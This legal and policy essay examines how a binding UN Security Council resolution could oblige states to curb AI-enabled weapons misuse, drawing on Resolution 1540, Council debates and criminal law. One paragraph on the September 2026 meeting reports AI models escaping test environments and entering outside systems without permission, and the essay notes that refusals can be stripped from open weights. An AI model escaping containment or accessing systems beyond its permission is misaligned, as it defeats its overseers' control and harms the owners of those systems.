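# Drafting a Binding UN Resolution on AI-Enabled Weapons Misuse: State Duties and Covered AI Systems

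## What a binding resolution on AI-enabled weapons misuse would contain

A binding United Nations resolution on AI-enabled weapons misuse would require every UN member state to stop private persons and groups from using artificial intelligence to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Security Council, the fifteen-member UN body responsible for international peace and security, can adopt such a resolution but has not yet done so. Its 2004 Resolution 1540 is a precedent, requiring all states to have "appropriate effective" laws against non-State actors making or acquiring these weapons. The resolution defines a non-State actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of a state, which includes companies and lone chemists as well as terrorist groups. Resolution 1540 does not mention AI, so a new text would have to define governments' duties to each other concerning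 AI models, the firms that build them and the people who use them.

### How the Council binds states

The Council's power over governments comes from Article 25 of the UN Charter, in which members agree "to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Members must comply even if they opposed a decision or had no seat when the Council voted. A treaty binds only the states that join it, which is why people who worry that a single state will have lax rules look to the Council. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

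When the Council wants to impose measures on every state, it normally acts under Chapter VII of the Charter. It first determines under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists, then decides under Article 41 on measures short of armed force. The threat can be general. Resolution 1373, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, required all states to criminalize the financing of terrorism, without targeting a particular country or setting an end date. Resolution 1540 follows the same pattern. Some governments and international lawyers object that fifteen states should not legislate for 193, and an AI resolution would revive that objection.

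Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's Charter obligations prevail over conflicting obligations under any other international agreement. In the Lockerbie case, Libya claimed a right under a 1971 aviation treaty to try the suspects in the airliner bombing at home. In 1992 the International Court of Justice declined to protect that right provisionally, because Libya's duty to obey a Security Council resolution on surrendering the suspects appeared to override it. An AI resolution could likewise override treaty promises about trade or scientific exchange, unless the drafters add a savings clause stating that the resolution does not affect named rights or treaties.

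Binding force also depends on the wording of each operative paragraph, the numbered paragraphs in which the Council decides, requests or recommends something. "Decides that all States shall" creates a duty, while "calls upon", "urges" and "encourages" generally express a recommendation. But Article 41 itself uses "call upon" for measures that members must apply, and in its 1971 opinion on Namibia the International Court of Justice treated as binding a paragraph that opened with "Calls upon all States". The Court considers the terms of the resolution, the discussions before the vote, the Charter provisions that the Council invoked and the surrounding circumstances. Drafters can avoid later argument over whether a paragraph creates a duty by using "decides".

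The resolution would bind companies only through national law. If the Security Council decided that all states must require AI developers to test their models for weapons-related abilities, a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou would have no new legal duty until its government passed a statute or issued a regulation under an existing one. Britain's United Nations Act 1946, for example, lets ministers carry out certain Council decisions by order. A regulator or prosecutor would then have to apply the rule to firms. If the government never legislated, it would be in breach towards the other UN members, but the developer could lawfully carry on as before. The strength of any duty therefore depends on both the resolution and the national law that implements it, and national laws will differ from country to country unless the resolution is fairly exact.

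### The technology a resolution would have to describe

Two kinds of AI model matter here. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can be used for many unrelated tasks. Biological design tools are trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological systems. Someone trying to make a weapon might ask a general-purpose model for advice and use a biological design tool to design something. How much either would actually help is disputed, and the answer affects which of them a resolution should cover.

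Once training ends, either kind of model is a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, including by removing the refusals the developer trained into it. Lawmakers therefore face different situations depending on who holds the weights. A developer that keeps the weights and sells access through its own servers can watch for suspicious use and cut off customers. A developer that publishes the weights for anyone to download, making the model open-weight, can do neither and has no practical way to recall the copies.

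Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, which engineers count in FLOP. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text comes to

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

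Legislators favor the figure because developers can calculate it in advance and nobody has to judge how dangerous the model is. But it measures size, so a small model trained on viral genomes may fall far below a limit that lawmakers set with chatbots in mind.

In gene synthesis, a company makes DNA or RNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. This is one of the points where a digital design for a biological weapon can become physical, so it is also where someone can check both the order and the customer. These checks are called gene synthesis screening.

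### The meeting of 23 September 2026

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency, and its second in December 2024, under an American one, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Speakers at an open debate in September 2025 called AI a double-edged sword (United Nations, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*). The session that France convened on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026).

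France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called the meeting because of accidents that summer. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle*, Puel (2026) reports that Barrot described OpenAI models that escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and versions of Anthropic's Claude that entered a company's systems without permission. These were failures to control AI agents, and nobody was trying to build a weapon. One of the speakers raised the issue of weapons at the meeting.

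That speaker was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who named two main risks: misuse, for example by bioterrorists, and models becoming too advanced for their developers to control. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked the Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (Xinhua, 2026) describes his other two proposals. He called for evaluation and verification systems, so that states could assess advanced models and check each other's commitments, and for common testing standards, together with a notification system for AI incidents that matter to global security.

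Governments have, in a sense, already agreed to the proposed ban. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any means, including AI, and Resolution 1540 obliges every state to forbid non-State actors to do so. A sentence that only banned the use of AI for this purpose would add little to either. A resolution would add something new if it set rules for the AI itself, specifying which tests and refusals are required and which customers and files are covered. Amodei's request, as the press reported it, does not go that far.

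Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of advanced models, fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to share warnings. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report incidents. He also went further than the executives, urging governments to set up binding international frameworks, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, and calling for licensing of the most advanced models, according to Stanciuc's summary of his briefing. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, also wanted mandatory disclosure after incidents. But he argued for wider use of open-source AI because he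 thinks the greatest danger is a few companies or countries holding capabilities that everyone else lacks, an objection that a resolution restricting open weights would immediately face.

The United States rejected this general direction. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Council that it should be sharing best practices and helping states build their own capacity, "not establishing a global regulatory scheme", as quoted in The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. President Trump had told the General Assembly much the same the day before.

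It is hard to judge how much room this leaves for a narrow resolution. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that in June a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, had described talks with allies about coordinating responses to certain national security threats, even though the administration opposes working through international bodies on AI frameworks. Terrorists acquiring biological weapons seems to be such a threat, and a resolution on the 1540 model would leave regulation to national governments. But talks with allies are very different from a binding vote in the Council, and Kratsios's approach of sharing best practices leaves no obvious place for a duty of any kind. An American veto is a real possibility even for a modest text.

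A drafter could partly work with Russia's position. Its delegate wanted states to decide on controls nationally and any dialogue to be intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for giving development and security equal weight. His statement was friendlier in tone than the American one but committed China to nothing on a binding rule. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, argued that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports. France went furthest of the five, with Barrot urging states to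 write rules together within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI.

### After September

RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that the meeting ended without an international agreement. France continued its campaign elsewhere. Barrot later joined a video meeting organised by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister on oversight of advanced AI. In a post on X afterwards, he argued for common rules and mechanisms to ensure compliance, according to El Balad's *وزير الخارجية الفرنسي*. President Macron also held talks with about 50 participants in Paris and online. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026), he reported support for independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. Two of the three overlap with duties a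 resolution might impose, but Macron was not proposing a resolution.

The Council returned to technology on 24 November, in an open debate arranged by Latvia on resolving conflicts amid rapid technological change. Most of the reported discussion concerned armies, peacekeepers and disinformation, but speakers also raised misuse by private groups. Secretary-General António Guterres warned that increasingly autonomous military capabilities were coming within reach of non-State armed groups, and he told technology companies to recognise their potential legal responsibilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. India's ambassador called misuse of AI by terrorists and non-State actors a matter of grave concern, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026).

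No draft resolution on AI-enabled weapons misuse appears to have followed either meeting. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) mentions none in its preview of the November debate, but reports that Council members now have an informal group of experts on technology and security, which first met on 18 November. Members often circulate drafts privately for weeks, so one may still exist. Earlier in the autumn, members had reportedly tense talks over new wording on technology in a planned presidential statement on terrorism, even though such statements normally impose no duties, according to the Global Issues report of 11 September.

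Negotiations over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, are separate because they concern what states' own forces may use. But they show how two permanent members of the Security Council treat binding rules on AI. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that 163 states in the General Assembly backed negotiations on such weapons, and that the United States and Russia were among the five that voted against. Those two governments would give up less under a duty aimed at terrorists, since it would not restrict their own arsenals.

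Academic writing offers a drafter limited help. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) gives some support to the reasoning for extending Resolution 1540 to AI. It finds that the permanent members lack the consensus to create a new Council body or agenda item for AI, and it recommends adapting the Council's existing tools. Resolution 1540 and its monitoring committee are such tools. The paper also describes the link between AI and findings of a threat to the peace under Article 39 as underdeveloped, and recommends that the Council clarify it. This gap may be smaller for a narrow resolution, because the Council affirmed in 2004 that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is itself such a threat, whatever tools the maker uses. But the paper's recommendations are for briefings, better analysis and clearer legal thinking. They include no duty that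 a state could carry out and no definition of a covered model, and a resolution needs both.

### Five duties and three drafting questions

Existing laws and the requests of September suggest five duties that the Council could place on states.

| Duty | What each state would do | Whom its law would reach |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Punish the use of AI to make these weapons, and knowing help with it | Any person or group |
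| Developer safeguards | Require tests for weapons-related abilities, and measures to block misuse | Companies that build or offer models |
| Weight controls | License transfers of certain model weights, or require protection against theft | Whoever holds the weights |
| Synthesis screening | Require checks on orders and customers | Sellers of made-to-order DNA and RNA |
| Incident reporting | Require reports of misuse and attempted misuse to a national authority | Developers and synthesis companies |

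Amodei's ban belongs in the first row. The testing standards he and Altman wanted would inform the second, and all four speakers asked for some version of the fifth. Xinhua's account of their speeches includes no request for weight controls or synthesis screening, although screening is the only duty listed that would work the same way whether or not the customer had used AI.

Drafters have to decide how precisely to word each duty. A requirement to take suitable measures against AI misuse might pass a vote, but a government could then cite almost any law, even an old one, as proof of compliance. Specific tests and deadlines would make it clear when a state had failed to comply. They would also give every permanent member something definite to object to, and would require states with no AI industry to write rules for companies they do not have.

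Drafters must also choose which systems to cover. "Artificial intelligence" without further definition would include spam filters. A threshold based on training compute would capture the largest general-purpose models but may miss specialised biological tools. A test of what a model can do would track the danger more closely, but most governments have no body able to run one. The choice matters more for safeguards and controls on model weights than for criminal law, which can punish the weapon-maker regardless of the model's size.

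The resolution would also need a way to stay current. Developers release new models every few months, but the Council can change a resolution only by voting again, and any of the five permanent members can veto the change. The drafters could refer to an outside list or standard that experts revise, or leave the details to a committee. Either would avoid a new Council vote each time the technology changed, but states would have to accept in advance that a list they did not write could widen their duties.

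## Resolution 1540 and "appropriate effective" measures

The governments that negotiated Resolution 1540 also had to choose between exact and general rules. They listed the acts every state must prohibit and four kinds of control every state must have. The phrase "appropriate effective" left most of the remaining detail to national law. A committee has spent more than twenty years trying to supply some of that detail.

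### What paragraphs 1 to 3 require

Paragraph 1 requires governments themselves to refrain from "any form of support" to non-State actors that try to make, obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons (text reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). This duty has no qualifiers such as "appropriate" or "effective". A government that knowingly gave a terrorist group access to a state-run AI model for designing a nerve agent would breach it, regardless of its domestic law.

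Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit any non-State actor from manufacturing, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. The laws must also cover attempts to do any of these things, taking part as an accomplice, assisting and financing. A state that punished the use of a biological weapon but let people possess one would be in breach. The phrase "in particular for terrorist purposes" makes terrorism the main concern but doesn't exempt other purposes, so the ban also has to cover a chemist with no political aim. The paragraph doesn't specify methods, so it already covers making these weapons with AI.

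Paragraph 2 uses the verb "prohibit" and mentions neither prison nor fines. A ban without a penalty would hardly be effective, so in practice states need criminal law here, but each state decides how long the sentence should be and what a prosecutor must prove about intent.

Paragraph 3 moves from people to things. States must control "related materials" in four ways:

- accounting for the items and keeping them secure in production, use, storage and transport;
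- protecting them physically;
- policing borders against illicit trafficking and brokering;
- controlling exports and trans-shipment, with checks on end users and criminal or civil penalties for violations.

For a country with a laboratory that holds anthrax cultures, "appropriate effective" measures mean an inventory of the cultures, locks and guards, customs officers who can recognise a smuggled sample, and a licensing office that can refuse a foreign buyer.

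Paragraphs 2 and 3 together use "appropriate" eight times and "effective" six times, but the resolution defines neither word. "Effective" seems to be about results, so a law that nobody enforces would fail. "Appropriate" seems to be about fit. A state with reactors needs a system for tracking plutonium, which a state with no nuclear industry can reasonably do without. The difficulty is that each state judges this for itself. In its *Best Practice Guide on UN Security Council Resolution (UNSCR) 1540*, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe leaves each state to decide on its own export control system and finds no single model, but it still insists on certain key elements, starting with a clear legal basis for jurisdiction over the relevant parties. The World Trade Organization similarly notes that several states introduced export controls to comply, although the resolution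 prescribes no specific trade measures.

### The three definitions

A footnote defines three terms for the purposes of the resolution only. A *non-State actor* is anyone whose activity a state has not lawfully authorised, including officials who trade privately without that authorisation. Two months before the vote, the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan had confessed on television to running a network that sold to other states' nuclear programmes. His confession heightened concern about private dealers, according to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*.

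Resolution 1540 defines *means of delivery* as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and are "specially designed for such use". An ordinary crop-spraying drone therefore falls outside the definition, even though someone could fill it with a pathogen.

*Related materials* are materials, equipment and technology that could be used for the design, development, production or use of the weapons or their means of delivery. They must also be covered by a relevant multilateral treaty or arrangement or included on a national control list. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), the EU's export control law until 2021, repeats this definition in its preamble. Paragraph 3 therefore does not require states to guard a dangerous item that no such treaty, arrangement or list covers. The word "technology"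 might extend to AI model weights, but only if they too are covered or listed. Paragraph 6 merely calls upon states to develop national lists "when necessary", so a government has some say over how much its own duty covers.

The footnote to Resolution 1540 does not define nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution's drafters could rely on existing treaties for definitions of chemical and biological weapons, but the drafters of an AI resolution would have no treaty that defines "artificial intelligence model".

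### How the detail came later

Paragraph 4 set up the 1540 Committee, which consists of all fifteen Council members, for an initial two years. The Council has kept renewing it, most recently until 30 November 2032 through Resolution 2663 (United Nations, 2022). Paragraph 4 also called upon states to report within six months on what they had done. By March 2026, more than twenty-one years after that deadline, 185 states had filed a first report (Security Council Report, 2026) and eight had not.

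The Nautilus Institute's *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540* recounts that governments described their laws in their own ways, so the Committee had the reports transferred into a standard table for each state. In this table, called the matrix, each row names a measure, with separate entries for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and experts record which law covers it and what penalties apply. Some rows repeat the resolution, such as those for the seven prohibited acts, but the export section uses two terms that do not appear in it. There, experts also record whether a state has a catch-all clause, which requires a licence even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows that a weapon-maker wants it, and whether it controls intangible transfers, such as emailing a blueprint.

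The matrix is now the closest thing to a checklist of what "appropriate effective" means, and the Stimson Center credits it with helping states understand their responsibilities. However, it is a weak basis for accusing a state of non-compliance. The Committee presents the matrices as a reference tool for dialogue and assistance, and expressly says they are not a measure of compliance. An empty cell may mean that a state has no such law, has not reported one, or has nothing to control.

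The Committee used the matrices in its 2022 comprehensive review to assess states' progress. A background paper for the review's open consultations gave the share of possible measures that the experts had found on record worldwide. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2022), the UN office that serves the Biological Weapons Convention, repeated the figures in its statement at the consultations.

| Weapon type | Share of possible measures on record |
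|---|---|
| Nuclear | 61% |
| Chemical | 58% |
| Biological | 50% |

These percentages count laws and other measures on paper, not whether police or inspectors apply them. They also include controls that some states have little use for, so nobody should expect 100%. Even so, the biological figure is a bad sign for an AI resolution. Biological weapons are the main concern in Amodei's request to the Council, and after eighteen years of the general duty, states had recorded fewer measures for them than for any other type of weapon it covers.

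Official guidance took even longer to produce than the matrix. In Resolution 1977 (2011), the Council asked the Committee to consider preparing a technical reference guide for states to use voluntarily, but the Stimson Center reports that no guide resulted. The Council returned to the idea in Resolution 2663, and the Committee completed its first such guide, on national export controls, in late 2025, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs newsletter, *1540er Issue #4* (2026). States have no legal duty to follow the guide.

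This is partly because the Committee works by consensus and limits what its experts can do. They have no agreed mandate to approach a state unprompted, and the Stimson Center adds that they may not directly suggest how a particular state should implement the resolution or which risks it should address first. Even routine planning can stall. Laura Navalta, a British diplomat who works on the Committee, told UNODA that six revisions of the previous year's programme of work had failed to win agreement. The programme for 2026 passed after a single draft, partly because it avoided areas that could cause disagreement. Vague wording helped the Council agree on a text in 2004, but the Committee has faced the same disagreements each time it has tried to add detail.

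The next comprehensive review is due by December 2027. On 15 December 2025, the 1540 Committee published a paper on how it will run the review, according to its *What's New?* page. It has begun updating the matrices and asked states to send new information by the end of May 2026. Britain plans to redo its matrix across several departments. The work may be slow, because UNODA mentions that there are vacancies among the experts and that UN staff cuts are lengthening translation times.

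AI is already part of the discussion around the Committee. In 2022, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, urged it to deal with emerging technologies that "lower the barrier" for non-State actors, according to Security Council Report's *November 2022 Monthly Forecast* (2022). In June 2026, a symposium in which UNODA took part discussed AI, services that rent out capabilities online, and intangible transfers. The review could therefore allow the Committee to address AI without a new resolution, by adding rows on AI to the matrix or writing a voluntary guide. UNODA's account does not suggest that members have agreed to either. New rows would show which governments had taken measures, but would not create new duties.

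### A more exact resolution

The Council had taken a different approach three years earlier in Resolution 1373, on terrorist financing. That resolution defines the conduct that states must "criminalize": the wilful provision or collection of funds, by any means, directly or indirectly, by a state's nationals or in its territory, when the person intends or knows that the funds will pay for terrorist acts. The definition includes the act, the mental state and the territorial reach, so a legislator could copy them into a statute. States must also freeze "without delay" the assets of people who commit, attempt or take part in terrorist acts, of entities those people own or control, and of anyone acting on their behalf. SIPRI's *Appendix 11A. United Nations Security* also lists reporting to a counter-terrorism committee among the measures. The resolution gave states ninety days to submit their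 first report.

Resolution 1540 covers financing only in general terms. States must prohibit financing of the weapons and have "appropriate" controls on funds and services related to exports, but the resolution does not specify what a financier must know or intend, or require states to freeze assets.

Resolution 1373 took the core of its offence from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing, which governments had negotiated over many months but only four had ratified. No treaty contains a comparable offence or safeguard for AI models, so a drafter who wanted this degree of detail would have to borrow from national laws.

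Resolution 1373 also shows how exact wording can fail. It does not define a terrorist act, so governments used their own definitions. Some were broad enough to cover political opponents, which UN human rights experts criticised. An AI resolution could easily go wrong in the same way if it specified tests and deadlines in detail but left each state to interpret "model" or "developer".

The Council has been even more specific in resolutions on single countries. In 2006 it required all UN member states to block transfers to North Korea and Iran of items on control lists included in the resolutions. SIPRI contrasts these requirements with the general obligations of Resolution 1540.

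### Flexible or precise wording

Supporters of flexible wording argue that a single procedure would suit some of the 193 member states badly because their legal systems differ. Some states would implement a duty through a criminal code and others through licensing rules, and in federal states the central government may lack the power to do either alone. Supporters of precise wording can reply that the Council may fix a result and leave the legal means open, as Resolution 1373 did when it named the offence and let each parliament decide where in national law to put it. This argument is stronger for offences than for safeguards, since a duty to test AI models needs a regulator, and regulators differ far more between states than criminal courts do.

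Leaving national choices alone presumably also made Resolution 1540 easier for doubtful states to accept. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* recounts that the United States circulated its draft among the permanent members for months before the others saw it. Over a third of UN members spoke at the open debate in April 2004. India objected that the Council was taking on powers of legislation and asked "who will monitor the monitors?", but the Council still adopted the resolution unanimously.

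But the vagueness also caused distrust. At a Council debate in 2007, Cuba complained of "deliberately ambiguous provisions" that might permit actions undermining the UN Charter. A weak state may reasonably fear that a powerful one will decide what "effective" means and accuse it of falling short. Resolution 1373 also passed unanimously, despite its detail, but that was seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, so the vote doesn't prove that governments would accept an equally exact AI text in ordinary times.

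The best argument for flexibility is probably that a broad rule can cover new technology. Nobody in 2004 could have written a sensible rule for large language models, yet paragraph 2 covers a person who uses one to develop a weapon. A detailed rule on the computers of that year would be useless today. But such broad wording gives officials very little to act on. They cannot tell from paragraph 2 whether a state must make developers test their models or keep the weights secure.

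Supporters of precise wording care most about knowing who has complied, which is hard to judge for export controls in Southeast Asia. Paragraph 3 has required "appropriate effective" export controls of every state since 2004, and UNODA reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have enacted national export control legislation. It is unclear whether the other five are in breach, because they might argue that ordinary customs law is appropriate for their trade, and the text gives outsiders no firm way to show that they are wrong. The Arms Control Association called the resolution one of the most far-reaching attempts since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to deal with the absence of universal export control standards, but it is hard to find such a standard in the text.

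Limited state capacity is a reason both for and against exact duties. In 2007 South Africa, Indonesia, El Salvador, Pakistan and Peru all argued that reporting was difficult for small states, and a list of exact duties would give those states more to report. But states also need lawyers to work out what a vague duty requires, and the Stimson Center finds that states with less capacity struggle to set priorities among overlapping treaties, resolutions and export control regimes. A short, exact rule with a model law attached could be less work for such a government than a vague one.

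A state can comply with precise rules only on paper, for example if its parliament copies the required text into law but funds no inspectors. This is the usual objection to such rules, but the matrix percentages suggest that open rules have the same weakness. A more serious objection is that a precise rule may require the wrong measures, in which case every state could obey it without reducing the danger.

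Vague wording does less harm when states already share practices that give it meaning. In 2004 governments could interpret "appropriate effective" using existing treaties, nuclear security guidance and the lists of export control groups. The Committee's 2008 report included an annex comparing treaty prohibitions with paragraphs 1 and 2 of the resolution, and it referred states to a legislative guide with annotated models for the anti-terrorism conventions (United Nations, 2008). The Stimson Center thinks that sharing model laws and good practice produced some common understanding of the two words. Safeguards for AI models are much newer, and most governments have never written any. The same phrase in an AI resolution would therefore give states much less guidance than it did in 2004.

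### One duty in three wordings

Suppose the Council wanted every state to stop AI models from helping non-State actors make weapons. The three paragraphs below are illustrations for comparison, and their numbers are placeholders.

*Flexible clause:*

> *Decides* that all States shall take and enforce appropriate effective measures to prevent artificial intelligence models from helping non-State actors to make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;

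*Flexible clause with minimum elements:*

> *Decides* that all States shall take and enforce appropriate effective measures to prevent artificial intelligence models from helping non-State actors to make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, including, at a minimum: (a) a legal duty on developers to test, before release, whether a model could give significant help with making such weapons, and to reduce any such risk; (b) a national authority with power to obtain the results; and (c) penalties for developers that do not comply;

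*Detailed rule:*

> *Decides* that all States shall, within twelve months, prohibit any developer in their territory from releasing a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP unless the developer has tested the final version, with its refusals removed, for help with making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and has sent the results to the national authority at least 30 days before release; and shall punish each breach with a fine of at least 1 per cent of the developer's annual worldwide revenue;

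The first example is a state where companies build the most advanced models. Under the flexible clause, its government could cite its criminal law and the tests that its companies run voluntarily. Another government might object that a state cannot "enforce" a voluntary test, and the two could argue about it for years. The minimum elements would settle that argument, because element (a) requires a legal duty and a company's promise is not one. Each government would still decide what "significant help" means and whether developers may assess their own models, so two governments could set very different standards and both comply.

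The detailed rule would leave this state the least room, and it also shows what a number can miss. With the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 500 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens of training text comes to

$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times (4 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP},$$

so its developer must test it. With 30 trillion tokens the figure is 9 × 10²⁵ and the rule does not apply, although the smaller training run might produce a model that is nearly as capable. A developer could plan for this. The words "general-purpose" would also leave out a biological design tool of any size.

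The wording has different effects in a state whose only relevant business is a DNA synthesis firm. The danger there is that someone designs a harmful sequence with a foreign model and orders it from the local firm. Under the flexible clause, a neighbour could argue that checking orders is the most effective measure open to the state, and the government could answer that the clause covers models, not DNA synthesis. The minimum elements allow the same argument, because the general words still apply, but officials short of time would probably legislate only for the listed elements and pass a testing law that applied to no one in the country. Under the detailed rule, the state could comply fully by forbidding model releases that no one there was planning, while the firm went on filling orders without checking them.

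A state with neither kind of business could probably satisfy the flexible clause with the laws it already has under Resolution 1540, and report that in a paragraph. Under the minimum elements, it would have to pass a short statute and designate an existing ministry as the authority. This would bring little immediate benefit, but the law would be in place if a developer moved in. It might also cover a resident who altered an open-weight model and published the result, if the statute treated that person as a developer.

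The detailed rule would require even a state with no AI developers to prepare for test results it may never receive, by a deadline that is hardest to meet for governments with few legal drafters. The Council could exempt such states by limiting the duty to states where a developer operates. A developer looking for a country without rules would then find one, at least until that country's parliament passed them.

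On this comparison, the clause with minimum elements works best for AI testing. It would force the state with the advanced developers to legislate and would require fairly little of the state with no industry. Both this clause and the detailed rule work poorly for the state with the synthesis firm, and more detail about models would not help. The Council would need a separate paragraph requiring synthesis firms to check their orders.

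## Criminal law on weapons assistance and on AI tools made for crime

Of the five duties, the criminal law duty would be the easiest for most governments to carry out, because every state already has police, prosecutors and courts. It would also overlap most with existing law, since Resolution 1540 already covers making these weapons, and helping others to make them, by any method. A new duty would add something only if existing offences miss people who should be punished.

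American and British law show two ways to write such offences. Their weapons statutes punish people for making a weapon, helping with one or collecting instructions, whatever tools they use. A newer British offence punishes people for making or supplying AI models that generate child abuse images, even if nobody has used them.

### Weapons offences that apply whatever the tool

Section 175 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, stockpile, transfer, acquire, retain or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. A person who makes such a toxin commits the same crime whether they designed it with an AI model or a textbook. The section also covers anyone who knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation do these things. It doesn't mention helping a lone individual, so prosecutors would charge that helper under the general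 federal law on aiding and abetting.

Section 229, which covers chemical weapons, has broader wording on help and forbids assisting "in any way" anyone who breaks it. The section's breadth became a problem for prosecutors in *Bond v. United States* (2014). They had used it against a woman who spread toxic chemicals on the car door and mailbox of her husband's lover, causing a minor burn. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, and most of the justices held that Congress had not clearly meant a chemical weapons law to cover a local assault.

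The American offence closest to what a chatbot does is section 842(p), because it concerns information. Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* describes two versions. Both cover teaching or demonstrating how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing information about making or using one. Under the first, the defendant must intend someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence. Under the second, the defendant must know that the particular person receiving the information intends to use it for such a crime. A chemistry professor who explains nerve agents in a lecture meets neither condition. Jarrett Smith, an American soldier who gave bomb-making instructions online, pleaded guilty under this section and was sentenced to 30 months in prison in 2020.

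A separate section of the US Code, *Participation in nuclear and weapons of mass destruction threats*, punishes knowingly giving material support to a foreign terrorist power's weapons programme with up to 20 years in prison.

Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 forbids developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining a biological agent or toxin of a type and in a quantity that has no peaceful justification. The same ban covers weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Neither category would naturally include a computer model that helps someone design an agent.

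Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, or to view it online. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew what kind of information he had, but not that he had a terrorist purpose. Someone who saved a chatbot's instructions for making a nerve agent could therefore commit the offence without planning an attack, unless he had a reasonable excuse.

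| Offence | Mental element | Attempts | Defence or exemption | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 175 | Knowing conduct, with use as a weapon in view | Covered by the section | Protective, research and other peaceful purposes | Life |
| 18 U.S.C. 229 | Knowing conduct | Covered by the section | Peaceful and protective purposes, if type and quantity fit | Any term of years; life or death if someone dies |
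| 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Intent that the information serve a violent crime, or knowledge that the recipient intends one | No attempt clause, though conspiracy is a crime | None listed | 20 years |
| Biological Weapons Act 1974 | None stated for making or keeping; for transfers, knowledge or reason to know of a non-peaceful use | General law of attempts | Peaceful purposes | Life |
| Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | Knowledge of having the information and of its nature | General law of attempts | Reasonable excuse, including journalism and academic research | 15 years |

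Liability for an attempt begins fairly late in both countries. American courts look for a "substantial step" towards the crime, and English law requires an act that is more than merely preparatory. In Britain, a separate offence in section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 covers most earlier planning by terrorists. It punishes any conduct in preparation for terrorism with up to life imprisonment.

### Offences aimed at the tool

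Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The term includes programs, electronic information and services, so it can cover both a file of model weights and a website that runs the model. The maximum sentence is five years. A company can commit the offence, and so can a director who consented to or connived at it. The general law of attempts applies.

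Unusually, prosecutors need not prove that a supplier knew what the file was. A defendant who possessed or supplied it must prove that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. This defence is not available to people who made or adapted the tool, presumably because they would almost certainly know its purpose. The law also provides defences for crime prevention, the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom, and exempts internet companies that only carry or store other people's files.

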